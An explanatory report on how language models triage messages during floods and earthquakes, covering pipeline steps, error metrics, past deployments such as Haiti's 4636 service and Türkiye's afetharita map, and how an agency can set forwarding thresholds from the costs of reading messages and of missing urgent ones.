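# Reliability requirements for language models triaging information during disasters

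## What sorting disaster information involves

When a flood or an earthquake hits a populated area, emergency services and aid agencies receive calls, texts, social media posts and field reports faster than their staff can read them. Triage means sorting these messages by how soon someone must act on them. An urgent message is one that should change what responders do now, such as a request for rescue. In some systems, large language models (programs trained on very large amounts of text to process and write ordinary language) do part of this sorting and help condense the messages into reports. Triage covers only incoming information, not public warnings, which in the United States are the job of public information officers (Federal Emergency Management Agency [FEMA], 2020). Damage assessment from satellite or drone images is a separate field.

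### Who receives what

Emergency call-takers speak to people who are in immediate danger. During the flash flood in Kerr County, Texas, on 4 July 2025, two people were on duty at the Kerrville Police Department when the calls began at 2:52 a.m. They answered 435 calls, according to CBS News' *911 calls from deadly Texas flooding on July 4 are released*, and 106 of those came between five and six in the morning, which left each dispatcher about 68 seconds per call. The police chief said that once they had the basic facts and could do no more by phone, they had to decide to hang up and take the next call. The callers included a family breaking through their own roof, as The Texas Tribune (2025) reported from the recordings. Some calls from the county reached dispatchers elsewhere. A spokesperson told KSAT (2025) that many 911 systems send overflow calls to a neighbouring county, where dispatchers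 take down the details and relay them. A language model can work on any of these calls only after speech recognition has turned them into text.

An emergency operations centre sits further back. FEMA's *Emergency Operations Centers (EOC)* describes an off-site location, sometimes a virtual one, where staff from several agencies share information, allocate resources and support the crews on the scene. The Federal Highway Administration, FHWA, lists what flows in: live reports from responders on site, records of the centre's own people and equipment, and information about outside resources such as the Red Cross or the power company. Social media posts arrive as well. Purohit, Buntain and colleagues (2025), in *Engage and Mobilize!*, surveyed 153 emergency practitioners in the United States and Europe during 2022, and more than 75% said their agency used social media daily or weekly. Asked for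 the most critical barrier to using it in an operations centre, 36% chose a lack of staff or management support and 29% chose unverified information. Over 60% of the answers about job roles came from people doing several jobs at once, so whoever reads the posts is probably doing something else too. (The respondents were volunteers, which may have drawn in agencies already keen on social media.)

Aid agencies work on a scale of days and weeks more than minutes. After the earthquakes of February 2023, the helpline that CARE runs in Türkiye took around 800 calls in a month, and an operator recalled having to put the most urgent first. After the 2023 earthquake in Morocco, the Red Crescent there collected requests face to face and typed them into spreadsheets. IFRC's *How a Hotline Became a Lifeline* (2026), a case study from the international Red Cross and Red Crescent federation, describes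 the single database that replaced them. It also takes hotline calls, and it records each entry's date, location, channel, category, responsible team and status. By December 2025 it held more than 14,000 entries, and the average time to close one had fallen from 49 days to 7. Reports from the field can be much rougher. The Food Security Cluster, which coordinates organisations working on food aid, notes that early reports to OCHA, the United Nations office for humanitarian coordination, may come by email or even on paper, by hand.

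Whether a message is urgent depends on who is reading it. A request for blankets doesn't change what a 911 dispatcher does, but a shelter team may put it at the top of its list. *Processing Social Media Messages in Mass Emergency* (Imran, Castillo and colleagues, 2014) makes the same point with two examples. In a wildfire, local firefighters want to know where people smell smoke, while in a typhoon, UN agencies want to know who has no food or water.

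### One message, step by step

Imran and colleagues broke the processing of such messages into operations that include filtering, classifying, extracting, ranking and summarising. A working system runs several of these in a sequence called a pipeline, usually with a person near the end. An invented example of such a message, posted publicly during a night-time flood, is "water rising, two children, roof of 14 Mill Street".

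Filtering removes posts that have nothing to do with the disaster, such as advertising, jokes and news from elsewhere. The simplest filter keeps posts that contain certain words or hashtags. It could miss the family's post, which has no hashtag or storm name and doesn't include the word "flood". If the filter drops the post, no later step can correct the mistake. The family can't tell that nobody read it, and may wait for a boat instead of trying another channel. Keeping an irrelevant post wastes only a few seconds of a reader's time, but ten thousand such posts waste hours.

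Classifying assigns the message to a category. Much of the research uses HumAID, a collection of about 77,000 tweets from 19 disasters between 2016 and 2019 that people sorted by hand into ten categories. *Edge-Deployable LLMs for Classification and Value-of-Information Ranking of Disaster-Related Tweets* (Molek, Venable and colleagues, 2026) reproduces some of the definitions. "Requests or urgent needs" covers needs such as food, water, medical supplies or evacuation. "Injured or dead people" also includes trapped people. Any human reader would recognise the Mill Street message as a plea for rescue, but it contains no explicit request and mentions no injury, so neither category fits it neatly. Zhou and Zhan (2026) point out in *CrisisFake* that the category determines who gets the message. If this one were filed under "infrastructure and utility damage" because it mentions water and the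 street, it could sit in an engineers' queue until morning.

Next the system has to find the place. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Disaster Management* (Lei, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, in which a model marks the words that refer to a location and software may then match them against a list of known places. Even "14 Mill Street" isn't enough, because the message names no town and a flooded region may have several Mill Streets. A wrong match sends a boat to the wrong street, which delays help for the family and for anyone else that crew would have reached. Zhou and Zhan warn that a false post with a plausible address can become a rescue waypoint, which can do similar harm.

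Ranking decides the order in which people read the remaining messages. One approach is to score each message by how much of its information a responder could use. Molek and colleagues took ETHANE, a checklist for emergency reports (exact location, type of incident, hazards, access, number of casualties, emergency services), and turned it into six yes-or-no questions for each category, with one point for every fact the tweet states outright. On a strict reading, the Mill Street message earns three points, for a location, a kind of incident and a rough number of people. It contains nothing about hazards to the crew, a way in, or what the family needs. Molek and colleagues tried cut-offs of three and four points, and at four this message would go unread. Real requests also scored low. Of the 1,651 tweets in the "requests or urgent needs" category, 18 scored four or more and 410 scored zero.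 The score measures how complete a report is, and people stranded on a roof in the dark are unlikely to write a complete one.

A model can also judge urgency directly, but its rating may depend on the language of the message. Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, gave Llama 3.2, a small open model, the same short scenarios in many languages. It rated one scenario "Not Urgent" in Chinese, "High" in English and "Critical" in Latin American Spanish. Native speakers of four languages broadly agreed with one another on the same set. The non-English versions were machine-translated, so bad translation explains part of the variation, but a real pipeline that translates first would have the same problem. Such differences would put some people further down the queue because of the language they wrote in.

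Next, a person reads the messages the system forwards and decides whether to send a crew, ask for more detail or close the case. The reviewer may know things the messages don't mention, such as that a boat left Mill Street ten minutes ago. A hurried reviewer can dismiss a true report or send a crew to a roof that is already empty. Reviewers normally can't correct mistakes in which messages the system discards, because they never see those messages.

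The last step is the summary. In aid work it often feeds into a situation report, a dated, attributed document giving the needs, actions, gaps and key figures of a response. OCHA's guidance page *Situation Report (Sitrep)* lists governments, donors and agency headquarters among its readers. The family is now counted in a figure such as "40 households awaiting evacuation". If a neighbour also phoned and a cousin reposted the message, careless merging counts the family three times. If the model writes "evacuated" instead of "awaiting evacuation", a planner may send the morning's boats elsewhere.

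### Counting the errors

Suppose 1,000 messages come in and 20 of them are truly urgent. A system forwards some and discards the rest.

| | Forwarded | Discarded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Not urgent | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of incoming messages that are truly urgent, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of truly urgent messages that the system passes on, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of messages the system passes on that are truly urgent, here 16 of 65, or about 25%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-urgent messages that the system passes on, here 49 of 980, or 5%.

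Three out of four forwarded messages are false alarms, even with a false-positive rate of only 5%, because there are 49 non-urgent messages for every urgent one, and 5% of the non-urgent messages outnumber 80% of the urgent ones. If 200 of the 1,000 messages had been urgent, the same recall and false-positive rate would have produced 160 true alarms and 40 false ones, a precision of 80%. Precision measured on a test set with many urgent messages therefore won't carry over to a stream where they are rare.

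The F1 score combines precision and recall by taking their harmonic mean, which is twice their product divided by their sum. The system in the table scores 0.38. A system that forwarded only six messages, five of them urgent, would also score 0.38 but would leave 15 urgent messages unread. Accuracy, the share of all messages handled correctly, is an even worse guide, because a system that discarded every message would be 98% accurate, compared with 94.7% for the system in the table.

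Many systems score each message and forward those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold might catch 19 of the 20 urgent messages but also forward 196 that aren't urgent. The reviewer would then have 215 messages to read instead of 65. At a minute each, that takes more than three and a half hours instead of about one.

These invented numbers are close to real ones. In HumAID, about 2% of the tweets are in the "requests or urgent needs" category, though its compilers selected the dataset from some 24 million tweets, so the share in a live stream may differ. Gemma 2, the smallest model Molek and colleagues tested, found 81.9% of the tweets in that category with a precision of 9.0%. Those figures imply that it put roughly 15,000 of the 77,484 tweets in the category, and that about 1,350 of them belonged there.

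### Trained classifiers and instructed models

A trained classifier learns from thousands of messages from past disasters that people have labelled by category. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers match the labels as often as possible. The classifier learns what "urgent" means from these labels rather than from a written definition. It then gives each new message a score for each category. To add a category, such as people cut off from dialysis, the operator needs new labelled messages and must train the classifier again.

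An instructed model works from a written description called a prompt. *A Lightweight LLM Framework for Disaster Humanitarian Information Classification* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) prints its prompt in full. The prompt describes the model as an expert classifier of disaster tweets, lists the ten categories and four types of disaster, and requires one answer in a fixed format with no explanation. Without such constraints, the model often wrote free text, repeated the tweet or made up categories. Molek and colleagues instead gave their models the instructions that HumAID's human labellers had used, and asked for the reasoning along with the label. Adding a dialysis category would take one more sentence in the prompt. But if the model returns only a label, the operator has no score to set a threshold on, unless the prompt includes a request for one or the software reads out the probabilities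 behind the answer.

Early systems matched keywords. Researchers then trained classifiers on features they had designed by hand, and later used neural networks that learned their own features. After 2018 they moved to models such as BERT, which first learn from general text and then need fewer labelled examples. One family of these models, CrisisTransformers, learned from more than 15 billion tokens (words and word fragments) of text about over 30 crises. The newest systems prompt a general-purpose model, mainly because this takes less labelled data. *Extracting Disaster Impacts and Impact Related Locations in Social Media Posts* (2025) gives this reason. It matters a lot in the first hours of a disaster, when nobody has labelled any data from it yet.

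Evidence is mixed on whether language models given only instructions sort disaster information as well as trained models do. *Extracting Disaster Impacts* cites a comparison in which GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, given only instructions, beat traditional trained methods. Han and colleagues found that training worked better for a smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. It put 41.8% of HumAID tweets in the right category from instructions alone, 64.1% with a few labelled examples in the prompt, and 79.6% after further training on labelled tweets, known as fine-tuning. The training and test tweets came from the same 19 disasters, which probably inflated the fine-tuned model's score. The two results may not conflict, since the models differ greatly in size and older trained methods are easier to beat than a fine-tuned language model.

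How well a language model sorts reports seems to depend heavily on whether a category means what its name suggests. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) tested this on reports of armed attacks. For bombings, an instructed Gemini 3 Flash reached an F1 of 0.95, against 0.96 for the best trained model. For attacks that human coders had labelled "Unknown", the instructed models scored between 0.03 and 0.09 and the trained models between 0.61 and 0.65, because only the labelled examples showed what the coders meant by the word. HumAID also has leftover categories. Han and colleagues asked GPT-4 to separate "other relevant information" from "not humanitarian" on tweets their own model had confused. GPT-4 agreed with the human labels 3.3% of the time, and they attributed much of the disagreement to the categories themselves.

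Molek and colleagues' best model had an F1 of only 0.394 on "requests or urgent needs", even though the category has a short and specific definition. Neither the length of the definitions nor their order in the prompt explained the weak scores. One reason may be that the definition also covers money and clothing, so a donation appeal from another city could plausibly go there or under "donation effort". The models were small enough to run on a laptop when the network is down, and larger models may well do better. An agency can only find out by labelling a few hundred of its own messages, so it still needs a test set even though an instructed model doesn't require a training set.

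## Systems used in real disasters and what was recorded about them

An agency can learn from a test set how a model labels messages, but to learn what happens when responders rely on it during an emergency, the agency has to look at earlier uses of such systems. It first has to establish whether each one was operational use, a pilot or a replay. In operational use, people who can act on the output receive it during the disaster. In a pilot, a limited group tries the system under supervision. In a replay, researchers run the system on messages stored from a past event, so mistakes harm no one. Published accounts don't always distinguish these, and at least one uses "deployment" for a test on invented messages.

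### Haiti, 2010

The earthquake that struck Haiti on 12 January 2010 had a magnitude of 7.0 and killed more than 230,000 people, according to the United States Institute of Peace's *Crowdsourcing Crisis Information in Disaster-Affected Haiti* (2010). Haiti's emergency number, 114, was essentially out of action, but 70–80% of the mobile phone masts were soon working again. A small group of volunteers and aid workers set up a free number, 4636, within 48 hours of having the idea, and radio stations publicized it. People sent it 80,000 text messages. Most foreign relief teams couldn't read Haitian Creole, and a text message doesn't include its sender's location.

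About 2,000 volunteers who spoke Creole or French, many of them Haitians living abroad, sorted these messages without a model, using a web form that showed one message at a time. A volunteer translated the message, chose a category and marked its location on a map if the text gave enough detail. Volunteers helped one another with translations and locations in a chat room on the same page. According to the project's own analysis, Haitians in the country and abroad processed the most messages and were the fastest and most accurate. Fred Michel, a graphic designer in Montreal, processed more than any single foreign organisation. Someone who knows a district can often locate a place from a vague description that software can't match to a list of place names.

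The finished reports went out as a data feed. Munro (2010), in *Crowdsourced translation for emergency response in Haiti*, writes that from the launch the messages fed an improvised system for telling search and rescue teams about trapped people. The US military became the main responder, and within a week it was asking for more emergency messages. It also specified which ones it could act on, including requests for water, urgent medical cases, hospitals and clinics that needed supplies, and unaccompanied children, so the responders in effect defined "urgent".

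Students at the Fletcher School, a graduate school of international affairs at Tufts University, used the same texts to run a live map of Haiti on Ushahidi, a platform for plotting crisis reports. Meier and Munro describe how volunteers there picked out the most pressing translated messages and added them to the map. The United States Institute of Peace found that responders began to use the map, and that verifying and triaging so many reports was the hardest part.

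The 4636 project kept good records of its output. Of the 80,000 messages, 45,000 became separate, relevant reports, and the median time from arrival to delivery to responders was under five minutes. Munro had earlier given the average as ten minutes. If both figures describe the same traffic, some messages must have taken much longer than five minutes, and a requirement that covers only the typical time would not account for them.

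The service's effect on people in Haiti is harder to measure. The US military credited it with saving hundreds of lives and helping aid reach thousands more people, but this is the responders' own estimate. The project's description of where the help went is more informative. Search and rescue was a small part of it. Few people reported medical emergencies, and most of those, such as a car crash, were not directly related to the earthquake. The big agencies were based in the capital, and the most common response was to deliver supplies outside it. In one case, people texted from three different numbers at around the same time to report that the Morija Diquini area had received no aid, which made the report easier to believe than a single text would have. The area had bad roads and lay on the far side of Port-au-Prince from the airport. The World Food Programme made a delivery there and reported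 about 2,500 people. A system designed partly around rescue calls, as 4636 was, may turn out to be most useful for slower work such as delivering supplies.

In *Independent Evaluation of the Ushahidi Haiti Project*, Morrow, Mock and colleagues (2011) set out to judge the effectiveness, efficiency and relevance of the Fletcher map, including how widely organisations used it, between 12 and 26 January. Those dates leave out most of the life of the 4636 service, which moved to a commercial platform by the third week and from the sixth week passed gradually to paid workers in the Haitian town of Mirebalais. The project's figure of 45,000 counts reports that were sent out, whether or not anyone acted on them. The other 35,000 messages presumably included duplicates and chatter, but the totals don't show how many were real requests.

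### Türkiye, 2023

On 6 February 2023, two earthquakes of magnitude 7.7 and 7.6 struck southern Türkiye about nine hours apart, and more than 50,000 people died. Within hours, a group of programmers opened a chat server and started building afetharita ("disaster map"). *Using Machine Learning to Aid Survivors and Race through Time*, published by Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning models, is one volunteer's account of the work. The messages they worked with were social media posts from survivors and their relatives, including screenshots of texts that gave an address and what the person needed.

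Character recognition software extracted the text from posted screenshots, and a model then marked the name, phone number and address. To find addresses in ordinary tweets, the volunteers fine-tuned a Turkish version of BERT on calls for help that other people had labelled. A geocoding service then converted each address into coordinates and put the point on the map.

Working out what each person needed took longer. The volunteers had no labelled data for this at first, so they tried models that can match a text against any list of labels, which meant they could change the list as needs changed. They worried that a generative model would make up labels the rest of the software couldn't handle. Once they had labelled enough tweets, they fine-tuned BERT again, which took about three minutes on one graphics processor. But the categories, such as shelter or food, were too broad for a rescuer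 to know what to bring, so another team prompted generative models to write out the specific need as free text beside each point. When needs shifted, that team only had to edit the prompt. Within days of the disaster, afetharita used both a trained classifier and an instructed model for different jobs, and the team chose between them mostly by how much labelled data it had.

The volunteers focused on not missing requests. They ranked their needs models by recall and F1 on a held-out test set and chose a separate threshold for each kind of need. They called the choice of metric an ethical question. It is one, because someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one family. For the address model, they built a page where anyone could enter a tweet and mark the output correct, incorrect or ambiguous. The account describes these checks on the models but no check on individual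 addresses before they appeared on the map.

The map was intended for search and rescue teams and volunteers, but the record of its actual use consists of web traffic. Gündoğmuş, in *How an Open-Source Disaster Map Helped Thousands of Earthquake Survivors*, counts 35 million requests and 627,000 unique visitors. The requests, about 56 per visitor, are almost certainly browsers fetching data rather than calls for help. The traffic shows that many people opened the map, but not how many addresses were right, how many points stayed on the map after help had arrived, or whether a crew changed its route.

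It is also not obvious that better information would have led to many more rescues. Sarı (2025), in *Disaster management following the great Kahramanmaraş earthquakes in 2023, Türkiye*, analysed 25 days of public statements by AFAD, the state disaster agency. AFAD reported 13,740 search and rescue personnel in the first 24 hours and just over 24,000 within 72 hours, in an area where the earthquakes had damaged more than 700,000 buildings. Sarı found serious problems with timely rescue capacity, coordination, and managing information on social media. When crews are this scarce, finding more trapped people doesn't necessarily raise the number rescued, although it can change who the crews reach first. Official statements are unlikely to show whether any crew used a volunteer map, so Sarı's study can't establish whether crews used afetharita.

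According to Hugging Face's account, false reports of collapsed buildings badly disrupted search and rescue, and electricity and stable mobile networks were lacking for the first 48 hours. A map built from posts therefore probably had the fewest reports from the areas where the network was most damaged.

### Replays and laboratory tests

While the volunteers were building afetharita, researchers at Aselsan, a Turkish defence company, built a similar tool in a few days. Toraman, Kucukkaya and colleagues (2023), in *Tweets Under the Rubble*, collected about 1.8 million tweets from the first 12 hours after the earthquake by searching for keywords such as "under the rubble". They labelled 1,000 tweets by hand, 250 per author, with one person deciding each label. Their best classifier, a Turkish BERT model, reached an F1 of 98.30 out of 100 for identifying calls for help, compared with 89.40 for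 an older method based on word counts. A second model, which marked names, cities, addresses and the person's situation, averaged 84.32.

The average score doesn't show how much worse the model did on street addresses, which rescue crews need most because a city name alone is of little use to them. It scored 93.76 on cities but only 71.13 on street addresses, which the researchers attributed to the length of addresses. In the demonstration, they ran the system on another 1,000 stored tweets. It classified 473 as calls for help, found names or places in 423 of those, and obtained a map location for 407. The other 66 calls, about one in seven, had no map location. The tool lists them separately, which is sensible because a person can still read them. The demonstration didn't measure how many of the 407 locations were correct.

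The 98.30 also needs some care, because 418 of the 1,000 labelled tweets, about 42%, were calls for help. If precision and recall were both 98.3%, the classifier wrongly passed on about 1.2% of the other tweets. At that same error rate, precision would fall to about 62% in a stream where only 2% of messages are urgent. That would still be very good, and much better than the small models that Molek and colleagues tried. The category is also broader than "urgent", since it covers appeals for supplies and donations as well as people under rubble. All the labelled calls for help came from the same 12 hours of one earthquake. The test was a replay, and Toraman and colleagues presented the tool as a demonstration for other researchers to improve.

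In November 2026, Texas A&M University announced a newer system of this kind, a language model fine-tuned to label each post by type of event, whether it is informative and the kind of humanitarian information it contains. Texas A&M's *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication* (2026) states that the system is still under development and that nobody has used it in an active disaster. The researchers tested it on human-labelled posts from several past events. They plan to turn it into an agent that emergency staff can talk to, which would need different tests because wrong answers in conversation are harder to count than wrong labels.

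Operation Ditwah was a laboratory test of a language model pipeline for triaging disaster messages. Cyclone Ditwah flooded much of Sri Lanka in late 2025 and killed more than 643 people, and thousands of messages, including rescue calls, repeated news and spam, overwhelmed the national Disaster Management Center. In *Large Language Model Pipelines for Crisis Intelligence*, De Silva announces the "development and deployment" of a pipeline for this problem, but it never processed the Center's messages. De Silva wrote 50 messages in the style of those people had sent during the cyclone and had a small, free language model label each with a district, a purpose and a priority. De Silva lists live validation with the Center as future work. The test was further from field use than a replay of real messages, because the person who built the system also wrote the messages.

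The paper reports no precision or recall for those 50 messages. Its main experiment tested temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. De Silva gave the model two complicated scenarios, a landslide at a tea factory and a failing intensive care unit. At a high temperature, the model invented details. It described a generator as failing now when in the text it had two hours left, and it added asthma to a report of a trapped person, which would move that person up the queue. De Silva reports consistent priorities at temperature zero, but the method section describes only one run of each scenario at that setting, which can't show consistency. A figure caption mentions 50 iterations, so the number of runs is unclear. Consistency also wouldn't show that the priorities were correct.

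The pipeline also has a spam filter that agencies should be wary of copying. To save money, it treats any message over 150 tokens as possible spam and either shortens it or, if it contains no crisis keyword, rejects it. Like any keyword filter, it can reject real pleas for help, in this case from people who write long messages. A better feature lets the model answer "None" for the district, so that a person looks for the location when the text doesn't give one.

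### Aid agencies and public authorities

iMMAP, a humanitarian organisation that specialises in information management, has gone as far as a pilot. Pizzini, Rukundo and Chataigner (2026), in *From Data to Decisions*, describe its "AI Situation Room", built around an agent called AISHA. The system scans many sources, compares the evidence, and drafts several interpretations of a crisis with a confidence level for each. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first finds relevant documents and the model then writes from them. Human analysts step in at critical stages. The intended readers are people planning humanitarian operations, so the system is closer to the situation report end of the work than to sorting individual pleas for help.

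The three iMMAP staff report that the pilots reduced analysts' mental load and made judgements easier to trace. They give no numbers for either benefit, and they don't name the disasters or say how many analysts took part. The benefits are plausible, but they are the makers' impressions. The Moroccan Red Crescent's case database, which needed no language model, has a more useful record because staff logged every case and could show how much faster they were closing them. An aid agency that pilots a language model could keep the same log from the first day.

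Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, a public research institute, released two systems in the mid-2010s, before language models could follow instructions. DISAANA searches Twitter posts for answers to a question, such as what a town is short of, and shows contradicting posts alongside supporting ones. D-SUMM groups reports of damage by area. Anyone could use them, so their availability during a disaster is weak evidence that officials relied on them.

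### 911 centres in 2026

Emergency call centres in the United States now use AI daily, though mostly for work other than triage. An overview by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) describes the communications centre in Jefferson County, Colorado, which has used AI since December 2022 and where an assistant handles up to 40% of calls on the administrative line. That figure measures the assistant's workload, but someone specifying a similar system would also want to know how many of those callers turned out to have an emergency and how long they waited for a person.

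Hamilton County, Tennessee, uses software that detects certain keywords during a call and alerts a supervisor, who can then follow the call live. If the software misses a keyword, the supervisor isn't alerted, but a call-taker is still speaking to the caller. This makes keyword alerts a much safer place to start than a filter that discards messages.

Short-staffed centres elsewhere are also handing non-emergency calls to AI, according to Iowa Public Radio's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026). Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reports that Westcomm Regional Dispatch plans to do the same in phases, with support for several languages. In Seattle, the fire department analysed medical 911 calls with AI for more than two years without telling the public, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored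 by AI without public disclosure* (2026). People outside the department therefore had little chance to ask for the system's error rates.

The most recent count comes from a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals, which Carey reported in *Survey* (2026) in early December. It found that 42% of 911 centres are "using, piloting or evaluating" AI. A centre that has only seen a sales demonstration could count as evaluating, so the share with AI in operation must be lower, possibly much lower. The survey also counted individuals, so if several respondents worked at the same centre, 42% isn't strictly the share of centres. Respondents thought AI should begin with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and they broadly agreed that it will never replace human staff.

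Built In's earlier *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* also gives 42%, but for centres that aren't using AI and would like to. Among centres that had adopted AI, one in four used real-time transcription, 19% used translation, and 10% were piloting automated triage or virtual assistants. When asked what would most relieve their workload, 49% chose automated triage, second only to translation at 55%. Call-takers seem to want automated triage much more than their centres have been willing to try it.

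Vendors describe the same market more confidently. Motorola Solutions (2026) announced AI agents that "deliver real-time translation and pre-dispatch intelligence to first responders". The announcement is a press release, and no independent record of the agents' performance supports it. An agency could still shortlist the product, but it should test the claim.

None of these examples includes a record of what the software did during a disaster. Handling routine calls doesn't test a tool under conditions like those in Kerrville that night. Transcription is probably the part most at risk, because every later step uses the transcript.

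### Products on sale and the people buying them

Many more AI products might be relevant to emergency management than have a record of use in it. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, identified 1,179 potentially relevant products. About half were either built for emergency management or had some documented use in it, and more than 40% were general-purpose products not designed specifically for it. "Documented use" includes any use at all, and it isn't evidence that the product worked.

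Jensen and colleagues found that most products cover only a small part of the work, so an agency would have to combine several. One in five needs another product to function. Most need technical staff to connect them, a steady supply of data and a continuous internet connection, which the worst-hit parts of Türkiye would have lacked in the first two days. Most companies don't publish their prices. Verifiable assurance about AI governance is also rare, so a buyer can seldom check how a vendor controls the risks of its system. Jensen and colleagues leave open whether language models can effectively support emergency management tasks.

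*Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) reports on workshops and interviews that Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, held with 49 people from 37 organisations between December 2025 and March 2026. Participants lacked confidence in the accuracy and reliability of current models. They also named situational awareness as their greatest challenge, in jurisdictions of every size, and one rural manager described "constantly having to filter through a lot of white noise". That challenge gives them a strong reason to use the models despite their doubts. The Markle foundation commissioned both this report and the RAND count for the same initiative, so the two shouldn't count as separate confirmations of each other.

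Many participants already used language models, the form of AI they mentioned most often, for research, note-taking, translation and compiling information. Some used a model their employer had approved. Others, or their staff, used personal accounts and said they entered only public information because they didn't fully understand how the provider stores data. Participants whose organisations had not approved a model worried that less experienced colleagues would miss a model's errors and base recommendations on them.

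The gains participants could describe were mostly in paperwork. One state official had cut the time needed to prepare a federal disaster declaration request from several days to hours, and one jurisdiction had reduced contract support costs by more than 90% on a document-heavy process. These savings are self-reported but fairly easy to verify from timesheets and invoices. If an employee uses a language model on a personal account to summarize information during a flood, the agency has neither the input nor the output, so nobody can verify the summary's effect. This operational use may be fairly common, since more than half of US local emergency management agencies have at most one full-time employee.

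## Writing requirements for misses, workload, speed and law

An agency can judge a triage system only if it decided beforehand what the system had to do. A promise of "95% accuracy" doesn't help, because a system that discards every message can meet it if at least 95% of messages are irrelevant.

A useful requirement starts from an action responders take. For each kind of message, the people who would act on it can say what they would do, how late the message could reach them and still help, and how bad it would be never to see it. The US military provided some of this information in Haiti when it told the 4636 project which requests it could act on. The answers below are invented examples for a flood.

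| What responders would do | Latest useful time | Messages worth reading to avoid one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Send a boat to people on a roof | 10 minutes | 2,000 |
| Take insulin to a shelter | 6 hours | 200 |
| Reroute a supply convoy around a washed-out road | Before it leaves | 20 |

The last column is the hardest to fill in. A shift supervisor can start by asking how many irrelevant messages staff should be willing to read to avoid missing one that matters. At 20 seconds a message, 2,000 messages take about 11 hours, 200 take 67 minutes and 20 take just under seven minutes. Reading for 67 minutes seems well worth it to avoid missing a request for insulin, and many supervisors would probably accept more. A miss also matters less if the information arrives another way, as when the people on the roof phone as well as post.

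### The forwarding rule

Let r be the cost of having a person read one message, m the cost of discarding an urgent one, and p the probability that a particular message is urgent. Forwarding the message costs r, whatever it turns out to contain. Discarding it costs nothing if it isn't urgent and m if it is, which comes to p × m on average. Forwarding is the cheaper choice when p × m is greater than r, or, after dividing both sides by m, when

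p > r/m

If m is 200 times r, the threshold is 1/200, or 0.5%. It is 0.05% for the boat in the table and 5% for the convoy.

A threshold of 0.5% means sending human readers even messages that are almost certainly not urgent. A language model that answers only "urgent" or "not urgent" probably won't do that unless the prompt pushes it to. If it picks whichever answer is more likely, its threshold is in effect 50%, which would be right only if missing a plea for rescue were no worse than having someone read two messages.

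An agency should check the derivation's assumptions against its own operation. The derivation assumes that reviewers recognise every urgent message they read. If they recognise only 80%, forwarding prevents less harm and the threshold rises to r/(0.8m), or 0.625%. It also assumes that a false alarm wastes only reading time. Suppose one in 1,000 non-urgent messages fools the reviewer and sends a crew on a wasted trip, and that the trip is as large a loss as reading 500 messages. The average loss from forwarding a non-urgent message then rises by half of r, and the threshold rises to about 0.75%. Both corrections change the threshold much less than raising m from 200 to 2,000 times r, which cuts it to a tenth, so the agency should spend most of the discussion on the value of m.

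Setting m is a moral judgement as well as a technical one. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review by European science academies for the European Commission, concludes that AI does well at standardised tasks with a lot of data but is not yet well suited to new situations or to moral choices and trade-offs. An agency that only tells a model to "find the urgent messages" leaves such a trade-off to the model. It would do better to have a named official set the ratio and record it in the specification, where others can challenge it.

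The rule also needs the model to be calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right. About one in 200 messages with a score of 0.5% should turn out to be urgent. If a model gives 0.3% to a group of messages of which 2% are urgent, the system discards them, with an average loss of 4r per message, compared with r for having a person read it. To check calibration, people have to label many messages with scores near the threshold and count the urgent ones. Among 1,000 messages with a score of about 0.5%, five should be urgent, but a count of five is compatible with a true rate between 0.16% and 1.2%. With 10,000 messages and 50 urgent ones, the range narrows to roughly 0.37% to 0.66%.

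Instructed models make this harder because, even when asked for a percentage, they may stick to round figures, which can't separate 0.2% from 0.8%. A reasonable approach is to treat the number as a raw score and use labelled messages to work out how often messages in each score range are urgent.

A well-calibrated model becomes miscalibrated when the base rate, the share of messages that are urgent, changes. If 2% of the messages in its calibration data were urgent but 0.5% of live messages are, its probabilities will be too high. If only the base rate has changed, the agency can correct each probability by converting it to odds, multiplying by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old (about a quarter here), and converting back. A score of 10% becomes 2.7%. If people also describe their emergencies differently from before, the correction fails and the agency needs newly labeled messages.

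Often the reviewers can read only a fixed number of messages, say 3,000 a day, whatever the rule recommends. The system should then sort messages by probability, and the reviewers should read from the top down. Only the order matters, so probabilities that are all ten times too high do no harm. Calibration errors do matter when one queue mixes scores from different sources, such as separate models for English and Spanish, because messages from the model with the lower scores sink. When the stakes differ between messages, the system should sort by p × m. With the ratios in the table, a 1% chance of people on a roof is worth 20 readings and a 5% chance of a shelter without insulin is worth 10, so the roof message goes first.

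The agency should record the probability assigned to the last message its reviewers reach. If that is 3% and the forwarding rule sets the threshold at 0.5%, messages between 0.5% and 3% go unread even though the agency's own figures make them worth reading. The number of these messages measures the staff shortage, and a manager can show it to whoever sets the budget.

### A day of 100,000 messages

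With 500 urgent messages in 100,000, the base rate is 0.5%. Reading every message at 20 seconds each would take 556 hours, or about 70 eight-hour shifts. Suppose the agency sets a recall target of 95%, so the system must pass on at least 475 urgent messages and may miss at most 25. The target limits misses but hardly affects the workload, which depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate.

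| Recall | False-positive rate | Urgent forwarded | Non-urgent forwarded | Total forwarded | Precision | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 475 | 995 | 1,470 | 32% | 8 |
| 95% | 5% | 475 | 4,975 | 5,450 | 9% | 30 |
| 95% | 20% | 475 | 19,900 | 20,375 | 2% | 113 |
| 80% | 5% | 400 | 4,975 | 5,375 | 7% | 30 |

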